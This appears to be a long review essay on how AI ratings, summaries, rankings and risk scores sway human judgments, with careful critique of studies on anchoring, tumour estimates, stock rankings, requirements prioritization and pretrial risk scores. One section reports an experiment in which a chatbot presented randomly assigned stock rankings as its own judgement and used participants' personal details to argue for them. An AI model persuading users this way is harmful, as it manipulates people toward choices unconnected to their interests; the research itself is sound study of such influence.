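In the third study, 61 people rated 50 jokes and then another 40 with a predicted rating beside each one. Ten of the predictions were genuine, and the researchers had shifted the other 30 up or down by 0.5, 1 or 1.5 stars. On average, ratings moved by 0.35 stars for every star of distortion, and the effect did not level off within that range. But some people followed the predictions closely and others hardly at all. The correlation between the distortion and a person's own shift averaged 0.37 and ranged from −0.27 to 0.87.

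| What people rated | Ratings on display | Gap between high and low, in stars | Share of the displayed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One TV episode, number shown before viewing | 1.5 or 4.5, invented | 0.70 | 23% |
| The same episode, number shown after viewing | 1.5 or 4.5, invented | 0.55 | 18% |
| The same episode, number shown before viewing by an "early stage" system | 1.5 or 4.5, invented | 0.25 | 8% |
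| Various TV episodes | True prediction plus or minus 1.5 | 0.52 | 17% |
| Jokes | True prediction plus or minus 1.5 | 1.06 | 35% |

A shift of this size could occur without anyone enjoying the episode more or less. A viewer who mildly liked it could reasonably give it either 3 or 3.5 stars. If everyone in that position picked whichever was closer to the number on the screen, the high and low groups' ratings could differ by as much as half a star.

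Willingness to pay is a useful check on this because prices are on a different scale, so rounding to the nearest half-star can't explain a change in them. *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay*, by the same team, examines this question. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019) summarises the earlier research as showing a significant influence on economic behaviour as well as on ratings, so the effect is less likely to be only a change in how people use stars. But the three rating studies collected each rating once, straight after the episode or joke, so they can't distinguish a temporary shift from a lasting one.

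### Whether following the number is a mistake

The main objection to the anchoring interpretation is that people may be learning from the prediction, which would make "bias" the wrong word for the result. Learning is easier to distinguish from anchoring in a task with a correct answer.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, studied such a task. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI system's estimates on view. Researchers often describe the result of such an experiment with a measure called the weight of advice:

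weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

An expert who first says 30%, sees an AI estimate of 50% and settles on 40% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored it, and 1 means she adopted it completely.

The best weight depends on how accurate each side is. If the expert and the AI system both make unbiased errors that are independent of each other, the weight that gives the smallest average squared error is

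w = σ²(expert) / (σ²(expert) + σ²(AI))

where σ² is the variance of each one's errors. When the two are equally accurate, this comes to 0.5. When the AI system's error variance is half the expert's, it rises to two thirds. Rosbach and colleagues also cite 0.5 as a generally rational use of independent, well-intentioned advice, and note that in earlier research people moved only about 30% of the way on average.

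In Rosbach and colleagues' statistical model, the AI system's estimate had almost as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own first estimate. If the two weights add up to one, the AI system's share is just under 0.5. By the benchmark they cite, this is close to the right weight for an equally good second opinion, although they treat it as confirmation of anchoring bias. The experts were also more accurate overall with the AI system than without it. The better evidence of bias is that experts abandoned a correct first assessment after seeing a wrong AI estimate, at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

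The near-equal weights may also overstate the AI system's influence, because no group repeated the task without it. An expert who ignored the AI system and just looked at the image again could still give a second estimate closer to the system's than to her own first one, since a careful second look and a good AI estimate would both be close to the true percentage.

With the tumour cells, someone can check whether moving towards the advice brought the expert closer to the truth. There is no such check on how much a viewer liked a comedy, so nobody can say whether a weight of 0.2 was too high for her or 0.4 would have been better. The same is true of how much exercise or a book chapter should matter to the person who lists them.

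Even without a correct answer, researchers can test when people follow a predicted rating. If people treat the rating as information, they should follow it more when they know little about the item and when they trust the source. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment that tested the first prediction with more than 1,000 MovieLens users over six months. For each user, the researchers randomly divided the 750 films that the site's algorithm rated highest into three groups. The site could recommend films from one group. Films from another appeared only in surveys that asked how good the user expected them to be, which drew attention to them without recommending them. Films in the control group were neither recommended nor included in the surveys.

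Users watched about 1.2% of the control films, 1.4% of the films that appeared only in surveys and 3.0% of the films in the recommendation group, so most of the increase came from something other than awareness of the film. When users had been unsure how good a film was, a recommendation made them surer and moved their expectations towards the site's prediction. Recommendations also raised the chance of a visit to a film's details page by 4.5 percentage points, from a base of 1.2%, and users who visited the page changed their expectations more.

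This is good evidence that people use predictions to learn about films they haven't seen. It doesn't rule out anchoring, since anchors also have more influence on people who feel they know little about a subject. The site's predictions were genuine, so the experiment can't show what users would have done with false ones.

The invented ratings in the first laboratory study come closer to separating the two explanations. The researchers assigned ratings of 1.5 or 4.5 at random, so the ratings contained no information about the episode, and they still shifted participants' answers. But participants didn't know the ratings were random, and it isn't irrational to believe a plausible message about oneself. A proper test would tell people that the number was random and check whether it still had an effect. None of the three studies did this, and the message about an early-stage system was only a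 mild form of such a disclosure.

The timing result is harder to explain as learning. A prediction can tell someone a lot about an episode she hasn't seen, but after watching it she knows her own reaction far better than any system does. Predictions shown after viewing still made a difference of 0.55 stars. Much of the change in ratings looks like reasonable use of information when people see a prediction before trying something, but when they see it afterwards, the change looks more like anchoring, or like uncertainty about how many stars fit a feeling they already have.

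The distinction may matter less to someone who relies on the number than to researchers. The people who saw an invented 1.5 could have reasoned well from what they were told, but their ratings still moved in a direction someone else had chosen.

### AI summaries and their position

Chat assistants and search engines now often give people a written summary instead of a number. Experiments with these summaries help with the dispute over information because researchers can keep the text the same and change only where or when people see it.

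In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results pages about debated health issues. The pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, one that stressed harms, or, as a control, no summary. Both kinds of summary moved attitudes towards their position by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The summaries about harms also shifted what people intended to do and which policies they supported, by a little over 0.2 standard deviations. The summaries about benefits had no significant effect on either, but the difference in these effects between the two kinds of summary was not significant.

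These results could be due entirely to what the summaries said. The effect of position is more informative, because the summary was on the page either way. Placing it at the top instead of in the middle moved attitudes further by 0.17 standard deviations for the summaries about harms and 0.10 for those about benefits, though only the first was significant on its own. Position made no significant difference to intentions or policy support. People may be more likely to read a summary at the top, in which case attention explains part of the effect. A task list could have a similar effect, since people may spend more time thinking about the first item.

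In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) gave all 278 participants both an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews themselves. Participants considered buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. They read each product's description and said how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it. They answered again after reading either the summary or the reviews, and a third time after reading the other. The researchers used real summaries from Amazon and reversed them when they needed the opposite verdict, for example by changing a camera's autofocus from fast to slow.

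People's judgments moved towards the AI summaries, and moved further when the summary was negative than when it was positive. When the summary and the reviews disagreed, people sided more with the reviews. Order had the largest effect. The summary had more influence when people read it before the reviews than after, while the reviews had about the same influence either way.

Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even though the summaries sometimes changed their answers more. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may not recognise how much they rely on summaries. That is plausible, but a summary can also influence people without their finding it helpful. Someone might find a summary too vague to be helpful and still decide against a camera that it describes as unreliable. A more direct test would be to ask people how much the summary had changed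 their minds and compare their answers with the actual change.

### Judging first

Asking people for their own answer before they see a rating doesn't remove the rating's influence. The three laboratory studies didn't test this, because everyone who saw a prediction saw it before giving a rating, but other experiments did. The MovieLens users in Cosley and colleagues' study had already rated the films they were re-rating, the pathologists had judged the same images alone two weeks earlier, and the shoppers had answered once from the product description. All three groups still moved towards what they saw next.

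None of these experiments included a comparison group that skipped the first judgement, so they can't show whether judging first reduces the effect. All the shoppers had committed to an answer at least once before they read the AI summary, but the summary had less influence on those who had also read the reviews by then. Reading order alone doesn't explain this, because the reviews were as influential when read second as when read first. Forming a view from the underlying evidence may therefore reduce the summary's influence more than just writing down an answer does. Among the pathologists, those with more experience and those more confident in their unaided estimates also relied less on the AI system, but this is a correlation and doesn't show whether asking for a first estimate helps.

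A first judgement is still useful as a record. Someone who ranks her own tasks before asking an assistant can see afterwards which items moved and consider whether the assistant gave her a reason to move them.

*De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* describes an algorithm that adjusts ratings people gave after seeing a prediction, to keep the prediction's influence from distorting the system's later recommendations. This can correct the system's data, but it does not reverse any change in people's opinions.

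## Rankings of stocks and software requirements revised after AI advice

Unlike a predicted rating, a ranking puts some items below others, and a chat assistant can defend its ranking when the user disagrees. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) tested how much such a defence changes the rankings people have already made.

The researchers recruited 240 US adults who had invested in shares before, and registered their analysis plan in advance. Each participant ranked three real pharmaceutical companies, identified only as A, B and C, from most to least attractive as a long-term investment. Participants saw share prices, financial figures and written cases for and against each company. They also rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to invest in each company and how confident they were in their ranking.

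The researchers chose companies that were about equally good prospects, so that the best order would depend on what an investor cared about, such as growth or safety. A decision like this, with several defensible answers, is called preference-sensitive. All six possible orders appeared among the first rankings.

Each participant then discussed the stocks with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The software gave the chatbot one of the six rankings to defend, rotating through them as people arrived, regardless of what each person had chosen. The chatbot presented the ranking as its own judgement. It supported its first choice with figures, then compared first with second and second with third, acknowledging a strength of the lower-ranked stock each time. It was instructed not to ask anyone to change their ranking and to remind people that the decision was theirs. After at least five messages,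 participants ranked the stocks again with the conversation still on screen.

The researchers varied two kinds of personalization, which gave four groups of 60. Style-based personalization matched the chatbot's tone, reply length and hedging to the participant's personality scores. Context-based personalization gave the chatbot the participant's age group, occupation, income, household, location and values, among other details, and required it to connect every reply to a fact about the participant's life. One group got both, one got neither, and the other two got one each. The evidence and the sequence of arguments were the same for everyone, and even the chatbot with no personalization had the participant's first ranking and the reasons for it.

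### Counting the distance between two rankings

To tell whether someone had moved towards the chatbot's ranking, the researchers needed a way to measure the distance between two rankings. A common measure is the Kendall tau distance, which is the number of pairs of items that appear in opposite orders in the two rankings. It equals the smallest number of swaps of neighbouring items needed to turn one ranking into the other.

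Suppose a person starts with the ranking ABC and the chatbot argues for CBA. The two rankings differ on all three pairs, so they are three swaps apart. If she revises her ranking to BAC, she now agrees with the chatbot that B beats A, but still puts both above C. Her ranking is then two swaps from the chatbot's, one closer than before.

Rahman and colleagues used Kendall distance for the size of a change, but measured movement towards the chatbot with the Spearman footrule. The footrule adds up how many places each item has to move:

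F(x, y) = sum over all items of |position in x − position in y|

Movement towards the chatbot is the footrule distance from its ranking before the conversation minus the distance after it. From ABC to the chatbot's CBA, stocks A and C each move two places and B does not move, so the distance is 4. From BAC to CBA, C moves two places and A and B move one each, so the distance is also 4. By this measure, the person who went from ABC to BAC did not move towards the chatbot.

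| Person's ranking | Swaps away from CBA | Footrule distance from CBA |
|---|---|---|
| CBA | 0 | 0 |
| BCA | 1 | 2 |
| CAB | 1 | 2 |
| BAC | 2 | 4 |
| ACB | 2 | 4 |
| ABC | 3 | 4 |

The footrule puts half of the possible rankings at the maximum distance, so it misses some partial movement. The preregistration specified Kendall distance throughout, but the researchers say they switched because the footrule is closer to the weight of advice, which also measures how far a person moves towards an adviser. They report that both distances lead to the same conclusions. Neither gives extra weight to the top of the list, so swapping the first two items counts the same as swapping the last two, although on a to-do list the first swap is more likely to change what someone does next.

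### What the tailored arguments changed

Across the two groups with context-based personalization, 59.2% of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% across the two groups without it. Among participants who received neither form of personalization, 26.7% changed their ranking. The odds of a larger move towards the chatbot's ranking were about twice as high with context-based personalization (odds ratio 2.04, 95% confidence interval 1.23 to 3.38).

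Style matching had a less certain effect. With it, 53.3% of people changed their ranking, compared with 40.8% without it. This difference was not significant after correction for the number of tests. The published totals imply that 26.7% changed their ranking with neither style matching nor context, 43.3% with style matching alone, 55.0% with context alone, and 63.3% with both. These differences are big enough that I would not conclude that style matching has no effect, especially since participants noticed it much less than the use of their personal details.

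The study had no group that ranked the stocks twice without an AI system arguing for a ranking. Some people would have changed their minds anyway after another look at the figures, so the chatbot did not cause all of the 26.7%. The rotation of rankings partly makes up for the missing group, because changes unrelated to the chatbot's ranking would have moved people away from it about as often as towards it, for an average near zero. Instead, people without context-based personalization ended 0.98 places closer to it on average, from a starting distance of 2.67. Only one of the 240 participants ended farther away on the footrule measure.

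The software assigned the rankings without regard to the participant, so they contained no information about which stocks suited that person. The facts the chatbot cited were real and could have been useful, and a person's age or income may also affect how much risk they should take. But the chatbot used those details to support whichever ranking it had been given, and a participant with the same job and values could have heard an equally personal case for the opposite order. Participants did not know this until the researchers explained it at the end.

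In every group, people became more willing to invest in the stock that the chatbot ranked first, relative to the one it ranked last. The average shift was 27.4 points without context-based personalization and 27.6 with it. Personalization led more people to reorder the stocks, but it did not detectably increase the shift in their willingness to invest. The margin of error on that comparison is about 10 points either way, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

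One possible reason is that people give their most important criterion more weight when they choose than when they rate, as they did in the road safety experiment. An argument that begins "for someone in your position" may make one criterion seem more important, which could affect the ranking before it affects the ratings. The stock experiment did not test this explanation. But context-based personalization would have looked like a change in how much people valued the stocks if the researchers had collected only rankings, and like no change if they had collected only ratings.

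Rahman and colleagues found that neither form of personalization significantly affected people's ratings of the chatbot's response quality, the correctness of its ranking, its intelligence and likeability, two kinds of trust, or their willingness to use it again. A further analysis suggested that most of the differences were smaller than 0.4 standard deviations, a threshold the researchers chose after seeing the data. The exception was likeability, which was slightly lower with context-based personalization. The researchers could not tell from the data whether that difference was real or negligible.

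Participants who received context-based personalization rated the chatbot's advice as much more tailored to them (5.57 out of 7, compared with 3.39) and said it had influenced them more (5.20, compared with 4.46). The shoppers who read AI summaries of reviews may not have known how much they relied on them, but these investors had at least some idea of the chatbot's influence and still changed their rankings. A company that measured only user satisfaction would have seen no difference between the versions.

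### Disagreement and expertise

People who started farther from the chatbot's ranking moved further towards it (r = 0.40). They also rated its ranking as less right (r = −0.23) and gained less confidence from the conversation. Rahman and colleagues conclude that being sceptical of advice is different from resisting it.

The researchers acknowledge that part of the correlation between starting distance and movement is arithmetic. The 35 people who already agreed with the chatbot could not move closer, while the 113 at the maximum distance could move up to four places. When the researchers divided each person's movement by the distance available, those who started at distance 2 had covered 50% of it and those who started at distance 4 had covered 45%. The difference was not significant, so strong initial disagreement does not seem to have made people more or less willing to move toward the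 chatbot's ranking.

The shift in investment ratings was also larger among people who disagreed more with the chatbot (r = 0.31). The researchers note that starting distance limits how far a person's ranking can move toward the chatbot's, but does not limit the change in ratings in the same way. However, people who rank the chatbot's favourite last have usually given it a low rating, and unusually low ratings tend to rise a little when people are asked again. The study had no group that answered twice without advice, so we can't tell how much of the correlation this explains.

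The comparison by expertise was exploratory and relied on self-reported experience. Of the 152 people who called themselves beginners or intermediate investors, 52.0% changed their ranking, compared with 38.6% of the 88 who called themselves advanced or expert. The less experienced group also moved farther towards the chatbot's ranking, but neither difference was significant after correction. Less experienced investors did feel significantly more influenced after correction, and their confidence rose significantly more, by 8.8 points compared with 4.0 for the more experienced group. The more experienced group rated the chatbot higher on moral trust, meaning how ethical and sincere it seemed, even though they appear to have followed it less.

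The researchers found no reliable evidence that personalization worked better on novices. Context-based personalization seems to have increased the chatbot's influence at both levels of experience, although the groups may have been too small to detect a moderate difference between them.

### Rankings of software requirements

Software teams rarely have time to build everything their customers want, so they rank requirements to decide what to build first. A requirement is a statement of what a program must do, such as "users can reset their password". In *Influence of LLM Prioritizations on Human Decisions in Requirements Engineering*, Pir Muhammad, Berntsson Svensson and Inayat (2026) asked people to rank the requirements for two hypothetical projects. Participants then saw a large language model's ranking, with a justification written in either an intuitive or an analytical style, and could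 revise their own rankings.

Most participants kept their original ranking. Their confidence rose, and they said the task took less effort. They rated the model's accuracy and trustworthiness as moderate, and the style of the justification made little difference. Pir Muhammad and colleagues describe the model as a cognitive aid that reinforced people's judgement without replacing it.

The published abstract gives no sample size, no percentages and no measure of how far the model's rankings were from the participants' own. Without percentages, "most" could mean 55% or 95%. And if a participant's ranking was already close to the model's, her keeping it is weak evidence that she can resist advice.

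The rise in confidence also has several possible explanations. Agreement from a second source is a good reason to feel surer if that source reached its view independently. People may also feel surer because they have spent longer on the problem. The stock investors also became more confident on average in every condition, including those in which many had just abandoned their first ranking. Higher confidence after AI advice is therefore not evidence that a person has kept to her own priorities.

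*Selecting Cybersecurity Requirements* (Fujs, Vavpotič and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller experiment with 23 postgraduates in Ljubljana, of whom twelve were allowed to use a language model and eleven were not. The students listed 15 security requirements for a web application they were building. They labelled two as must-haves, two as should-haves and two as could-haves, and set the other nine aside. They then rated the six they had kept on eight criteria, including cost, risk and effect on users. The researchers found no significant differences between the two groups' ratings.

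This is weak evidence that language models do not change priorities. With groups of 11 and 12, the study would probably have detected only a very large effect. The researchers assigned the groups by where students sat, and those with access to a model did not have to use it. More importantly, they compared the ratings, not which requirements students chose or how they ordered them, so a model could have changed the whole list without affecting the result. Fujs and colleagues did find differences by professional experience on 5 of the 48 ratings, but with that many tests one would expect two or three by chance.

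### Why the results might differ

The gap between the stock and requirements studies may be smaller than it seems. Most people in the stock experiment also kept their ranking, 52.9% overall and 73.3% when the chatbot used no personalization. A majority changed it only when the chatbot used context-based personalization. The abstract of the requirements study doesn't suggest that the language model tailored its justifications to the participant, so the fairest comparison is probably with the stock group that received no personalization.

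Advocacy is the most obvious remaining difference between the studies. The stock chatbot defended a ranking throughout the conversation, while participants in the requirements study read a ranking and its justification. An adviser that answers each objection gives people more reasons to change their rankings than a static list does. Neither study compared an AI that argued for a ranking with one that only helped people think, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

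Dialogue is hard to separate from advocacy, because a conversation gives an adviser more chances to argue. But there is some evidence against the idea that more talk means more influence. People with context-based personalization exchanged slightly fewer messages with the chatbot than people without it (an average of 11.6 compared with 12.6) but changed their rankings more. Neither the number of messages nor the length of the conversation significantly predicted how much people changed their rankings. Since everyone had to send at least five messages, the study can't show what would have happened after one.

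The way an AI system delivers advice can also change the advice's effect. In the Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), 3,793 British and American adults faced four scenarios designed to trigger known biases, including anchoring. Some had no AI advice, some could click to see it, some saw it by default, and some saw advice that encouraged them to reflect. The effect depended on the design of the AI system and on the bias. The participants weren't ranking priorities, but the result is a reason to consider different forms of AI advice separately.

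Explanation format has had less effect in studies of software requirements. For their master's thesis, *Effects of Cognitive Load in Human-AI Requirements Engineering*, Praveen and Sasvihalli (2025) gave 61 people prioritization tasks with explanations as text, bar charts or confidence scores. The format had no clear effect on how much mental effort the tasks took. Together with the weak result for intuitive and analytical justifications, this suggests that presentation matters less than whether an argument relates to the person's own situation.

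Expertise could also explain part of the difference. People who work with software requirements may have firmer views about them than hobby investors have about three unnamed drug companies. This is a guess without a description of the requirements study's participants, but the stock experiment offers modest support because more experienced investors tended to revise their rankings less.

Stakes explain little because both tasks were hypothetical, with no money to lose and no software to build. Real consequences might make people check an AI system's arguments more carefully, or they might make anxious people more eager to let it decide. They would also change what a revised ranking means, since someone with nothing to lose can reorder three stocks just to be agreeable. Neither study followed people long enough to see whether the new order lasted.

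### When a whole group sees the same ranking

Teams often combine their members' rankings into one, partly in the hope that the errors will cancel out. This works only if the errors are at least somewhat independent. Suppose 101 people choose between two options, and each has a 60% chance of picking the better one. If they decide independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time.

Now suppose everyone sees the choice of an AI system that is also right 60% of the time, and each person has a 30% chance of copying it. Each person is still right 60% of the time. But when the AI system is wrong, each person's chance of being right drops to 42%, and the majority is nearly always wrong too. Overall, the majority of the 101 voters is now right only about 62% of the time, barely more often than one person alone.

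In *First Steps Towards Human-AI Ranking Aggregation*, Karge, Ferguson and colleagues built a formal model in which each member of a group makes a ranking alone. Everyone then sees the same AI ranking and revises at the same time, without discussion. In the simplified version they analyse, each person copies the AI's first choice with probability c and otherwise keeps their own. The option with the most first places wins.

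The model assumes that one of the m options is correct, that the n members' original choices are independent of each other given the right answer, and that they favour the correct option over every rival by an average margin of at least d. If the AI system is right with probability q, then the probability that the correct option wins is at least

q × [1 − (m − 1) × exp(−n(d(1 − c))² / 2)] + (1 − q) × [1 − (m − 1) × exp(−n(d(1 − c) − c)² / 2)]

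The second half of the formula covers cases where the AI system is wrong. Copying then removes some votes that would have gone to the correct option and adds votes for a wrong one, so the margin shrinks from d to d(1 − c) − c. The guarantee holds only while that margin is above zero, which requires c < d/(1 + d).

Karge and colleagues give an example with 50 people, three options, a margin of 0.3 and an AI system that is right 20% of the time. If each person has a 10% chance of copying the AI, the correct option wins with a probability of at least 0.16. With no copying, that minimum is 0.79.

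The drop from 0.79 to 0.16 is in the group's guaranteed minimum chance of success, and its actual chance may fall much less. The formula also undervalues good advice. Copying an AI system that is always right obviously helps, yet a 10% chance of copying one lowers the guarantee from 0.79 to 0.68. The researchers trace this to the voting theorem they borrowed, which allows for a worst case in which the influential voice endorses every wrong option along with the right one. The model can therefore show how copying might harm a group but not yet when AI advice helps.

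The stock experiment gives a rough idea of how much people might copy. Participants who initially disagreed with the chatbot moved 36% of the way to its ranking without context-based personalization and 58% with it. These percentages don't measure the chance of copying a first choice, but with a margin of 0.3, the model's guarantee fails once that chance reaches 23%.

Many priorities have no correct order. A family deciding what to do with its savings, or a team deciding what to build, combines its members' rankings to find an order that reflects what they care about. It still matters that members rank independently. If four out of five people put the same project first after reading the same AI ranking, they may appear to agree when some of them are only repeating the AI's ranking. The group can check by having everyone rank the projects before and after seeing the AI's ranking, then combining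 each set separately to see whether a different project wins.

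## Risk scores and how much risk counts in public decisions

The stock chatbot argued for a complete ranking, but public officials often receive a score for only one criterion and have to weigh it against everything else themselves. A judge deciding whether to jail a defendant before trial, for example, may see an estimate of the chance that the defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. The judge also has to consider the defendant's job, children and right to liberty, which the estimate doesn't cover.

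A score like this can change a judge's decision by correcting her estimate of the risk. It can also lead her to give risk more weight relative to her other aims, the same kind of change that reordered the four tasks on the to-do list.

Suppose a judge thinks there is a 30% chance that a defendant will miss court or commit a crime if she releases him. She counts that outcome as 25 points of harm and jailing him as 10. If jail would prevent the outcome entirely, she releases him, because the expected harm of release is 0.3 × 25 = 7.5 points, which is less than 10.

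Now she sees a risk score. If it raises her estimate of the chance of a new crime to 50%, the expected harm of release rises to 12.5 and she detains him. Suppose instead that the score is 30%, the same as her own estimate. She learns nothing new about the defendant, but the score makes her think harder about what a new crime would mean, and she starts to count that outcome as a harm of 40 points instead of 25. The expected harm of release is now 0.3 × 40 = 12, so she detains him. The risk at which she starts to detain people has fallen from 40% (10/25) to 25% (10/40), which will affect her other cases too.

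A risk score might change a judge's estimate of a defendant's risk, or it might change how much weight the judge gives that risk. Court records would look the same in either case. The difference matters because supporters of risk scores promise only better estimates, and changing the weight given to risk changes policy.

### A test with two simulated decisions

Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, ran the first large experiment designed to separate a risk score's effect on people's estimates of risk from its effect on how much weight they give that risk. They cite earlier studies, one with 83 law students and one with 340 judges, in which a risk score changed simulated sentences. Those studies compared only the decisions, so they couldn't show whether the score had changed the estimates or the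 weights.

Green and Chen recruited 2,140 US adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Of these, 1,040 considered whether to release or detain defendants before trial, and 1,100 considered applications for government home improvement loans. Such loans are meant to help people who can't get affordable credit from a bank, so deciding on an application means weighing the risk of default against aims such as equity and neighbourhood stability. Half the participants saw a risk score with each profile, given as a percentage in steps of ten and without a recommendation.

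To detect a change in weights, the researchers needed to know how risky the decision-makers thought each person was. Asking them would have drawn their attention to risk even when they had no score, which would have spoiled the comparison. So a quarter of the participants estimated risks and the rest made decisions. For each profile, the researchers averaged about 18 estimates from people who had seen the score and about 18 from people who hadn't. They used each average as the perceived risk for decision-makers in the same condition, and fitted this curve:

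log odds of detention or rejection = a + b × perceived risk

A higher a means people are harsher at every level of risk, and a higher b means they respond more sharply to differences in risk. If a score only corrects people's estimates of risk, a and b should be the same with and without it.

Seeing the score changed the curve in both settings. For defendants, with risk in units of ten percentage points, b rose from 0.60 to 0.87 and a fell from −2.74 to −3.88, so participants who saw the score were more lenient when perceived risk was below about 42% and harsher above that. For loans, b barely changed, but a rose from −4.15 to −3.41, which roughly doubled the odds of rejection.

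| Perceived risk | Detained, no score | Detained, with score | Loan rejected, no score | Loan rejected, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| 30% | 28.1% | 21.8% | 8.7% | 18.8% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 61.1% | 23.9% | 45.8% |

The loan scores improved people's estimates. Average perceived risk fell from 38.5% to 24.3%, closer to the 15.3% of these borrowers who had defaulted. The rejection rate did not change significantly, going from 22.1% to 23.1%, although lower perceived risk should have led to fewer rejections. Green and Chen used their fitted models to simulate decisions on more than 4,000 other applicants. If the score had changed only the estimates, rejections would have fallen from 22.2% to 14.9%. When the simulation also included the change in how people weighted those estimates, the rate was 23.2%. The researchers attribute the 8.3-point difference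 to the change in weighting.

A similar simulation for defendants suggests that the change in weighting widened the gap between Black and white detention rates from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points. Detention fell for both groups, but it fell more for white defendants (4.9 points) than for Black defendants (3.0 points). The paper reports the increase in the gap as highly significant, but the test reflects 1,000 runs of the simulation with the same fitted models and leaves out the uncertainty in the models themselves. The evidence from participants' actual decisions is also less clear, because the paper reports that the observed gap grew from 8.8 to 10.4 points, while the average detention rates it gives for each group imply an increase from 9.0 to 9.6.

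Participants did not seem to notice the change. When the researchers later asked them to divide 100 points among four considerations, people in the loan setting who had seen scores gave 39.3 points to the likelihood of repayment, compared with 41.0 from people who hadn't. None of the differences in either setting was significant. People who had seen scores also expressed slightly less support for basing decisions on risk. The weights people reported therefore differed from those inferred from their decisions.

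### Other explanations for the shift

Green and Chen considered whether the scores had only made people more confident in their estimates. Participants did not report more confidence, and being surer that an applicant is low-risk is a poor reason to reject her. The second point is convincing for loans but weaker for defendants, because greater confidence could make people more lenient at low risk and more severe at high risk, as the study observed. The researchers reply that the effect on defendants would be the same. That is true, but greater confidence would not mean that participants cared more about risk.

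The loan result could also come from how people use numbers. Without a score, someone might write 38% for an applicant who seems fairly safe. A person who has seen several scores learns that default is uncommon, and might write 24% for an applicant who seems just as safe. Decision-makers may also have had in mind a rough share of applicants to reject, such as the riskiest fifth. In either case, rejections would stay level while the estimates fell, and the fitted curve would rise even if nobody had come to care more about default.

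Green and Chen address the related objection that the scores affected decision-makers' risk estimates differently from those of the people asked to predict. Among applicants whose perceived risk fell, almost half faced a higher rejection rate when participants saw the score, and they find it implausible that the score made those applicants seem riskier to decision-makers. But if the decision-makers' overall sense of risk had hardly changed, chance alone would raise the rejection rate for about half of the applicants. Applicants whose perceived risk fell more also tended to have a more favourable change in their rejection rate, which shows that the decision-makers used the scores to some extent.

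The steeper curve for defendants may partly result from averaging people's risk estimates. People without a score probably disagree more about how risky a defendant is, so the average is a poorer guide to what any one decision-maker thought. This makes the link between risk and detention look weaker than it is. A score would bring people's estimates closer together, which could make the curve steeper even if no one changed how much weight they gave to risk. The paper does not report the spread of estimates separately for people with and without scores, so it's hard to know how large this effect is.

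The experiment is good evidence that more accurate estimates don't necessarily lead to the decisions one would predict from them. It is weaker evidence that people came to value safety or repayment more, especially since they didn't say so when asked.

### Caseworkers and judges

Green and Chen's participants were not officials, and their decisions affected nobody. In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of child welfare workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The county introduced a score from 1 to 20 to indicate the chance that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. That chance was under 5% for scores below 9 and 35% for a score of 20. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of 41 team meetings covering 207 reports. The county had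 randomly assigned some of those reports to teams that could see the score.

The workers discussed each report and reached a view before they looked at the score. They ignored middling scores, which didn't help them make a yes-or-no decision. One worker described a 12 as "a very neutral number". They paid attention to very high and very low scores, but mostly as confirmation. When a score conflicted with their view, they usually explained why the tool was wrong. They thought it relied too much on a family's history, for example, or lacked details such as the arrival of a new step-parent. In one case they decided against an investigation despite a score of 19.

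Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a score. The scores were 16 and 20, and both times the team moved towards further investigation. This fits their summary of the wider trial, in which workers with access to scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases and no less likely to close low-risk ones. The workers may have revised their estimates of the danger or become more worried about missing a child who needed help. One team also feared that a supervisor would overturn its decision "because of the score". Officials can therefore feel pressure to follow a score without changing what they believe or value, because they may have to justify departing from it.

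Forming a view first may have made these workers harder to influence than the laboratory participants, who saw the score with the profile. But it can't protect people completely, since the pathologists who had already judged their images still moved towards the AI system's estimates. The workers also knew that researchers were recording them, and the tool was new.

A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, compares decisions with and without scores more directly. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) analysed preliminary data from 1,891 first court appearances. Court staff gave the judge a printout only when the case number was even. It contained scores for the risks of missing court, new crime and new violent crime, along with a recommendation. With or without the printout, the judge then decided whether to release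 the person on a signed promise to return or to require a cash bond.

The judge accepted a signed promise in 74.4% of cases with the printout and 74.8% without it. Bonds above $1,000 made up 11.9% of decisions with the printout and 11.2% without it. The researchers found no discernible racial difference in the effect. The scores may have made decisions more lenient for women and harsher for men who were at risk of committing a violent crime, but the researchers describe this evidence as only suggestive.

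An average effect near zero doesn't rule out a change in how much weight people give to risk. In Green and Chen's pretrial setting, the average detention rate fell by only 2.4 points because decisions became more lenient at low risk and more severe at high risk. Imai and colleagues looked for different effects on safer and riskier people and mostly found little. But they sorted people by how they would probably behave after release, and had no measure of how risky the judge thought they were. Their design would also miss a gradual change in the judge's general approach, because that change would also affect the cases in which the judge saw no risk-score printout.

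For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 Pennsylvania criminal court judges about a risk assessment tool that the state introduced for sentencing in 2020. Only two consulted it regularly, and neither could remember it affecting a decision. Many judges called it useless or did not know where it appeared on the sentencing form. About half objected that such tools do not account for a defendant's humanity. Most said that the statistical risk of reoffending was not central to their sentencing.

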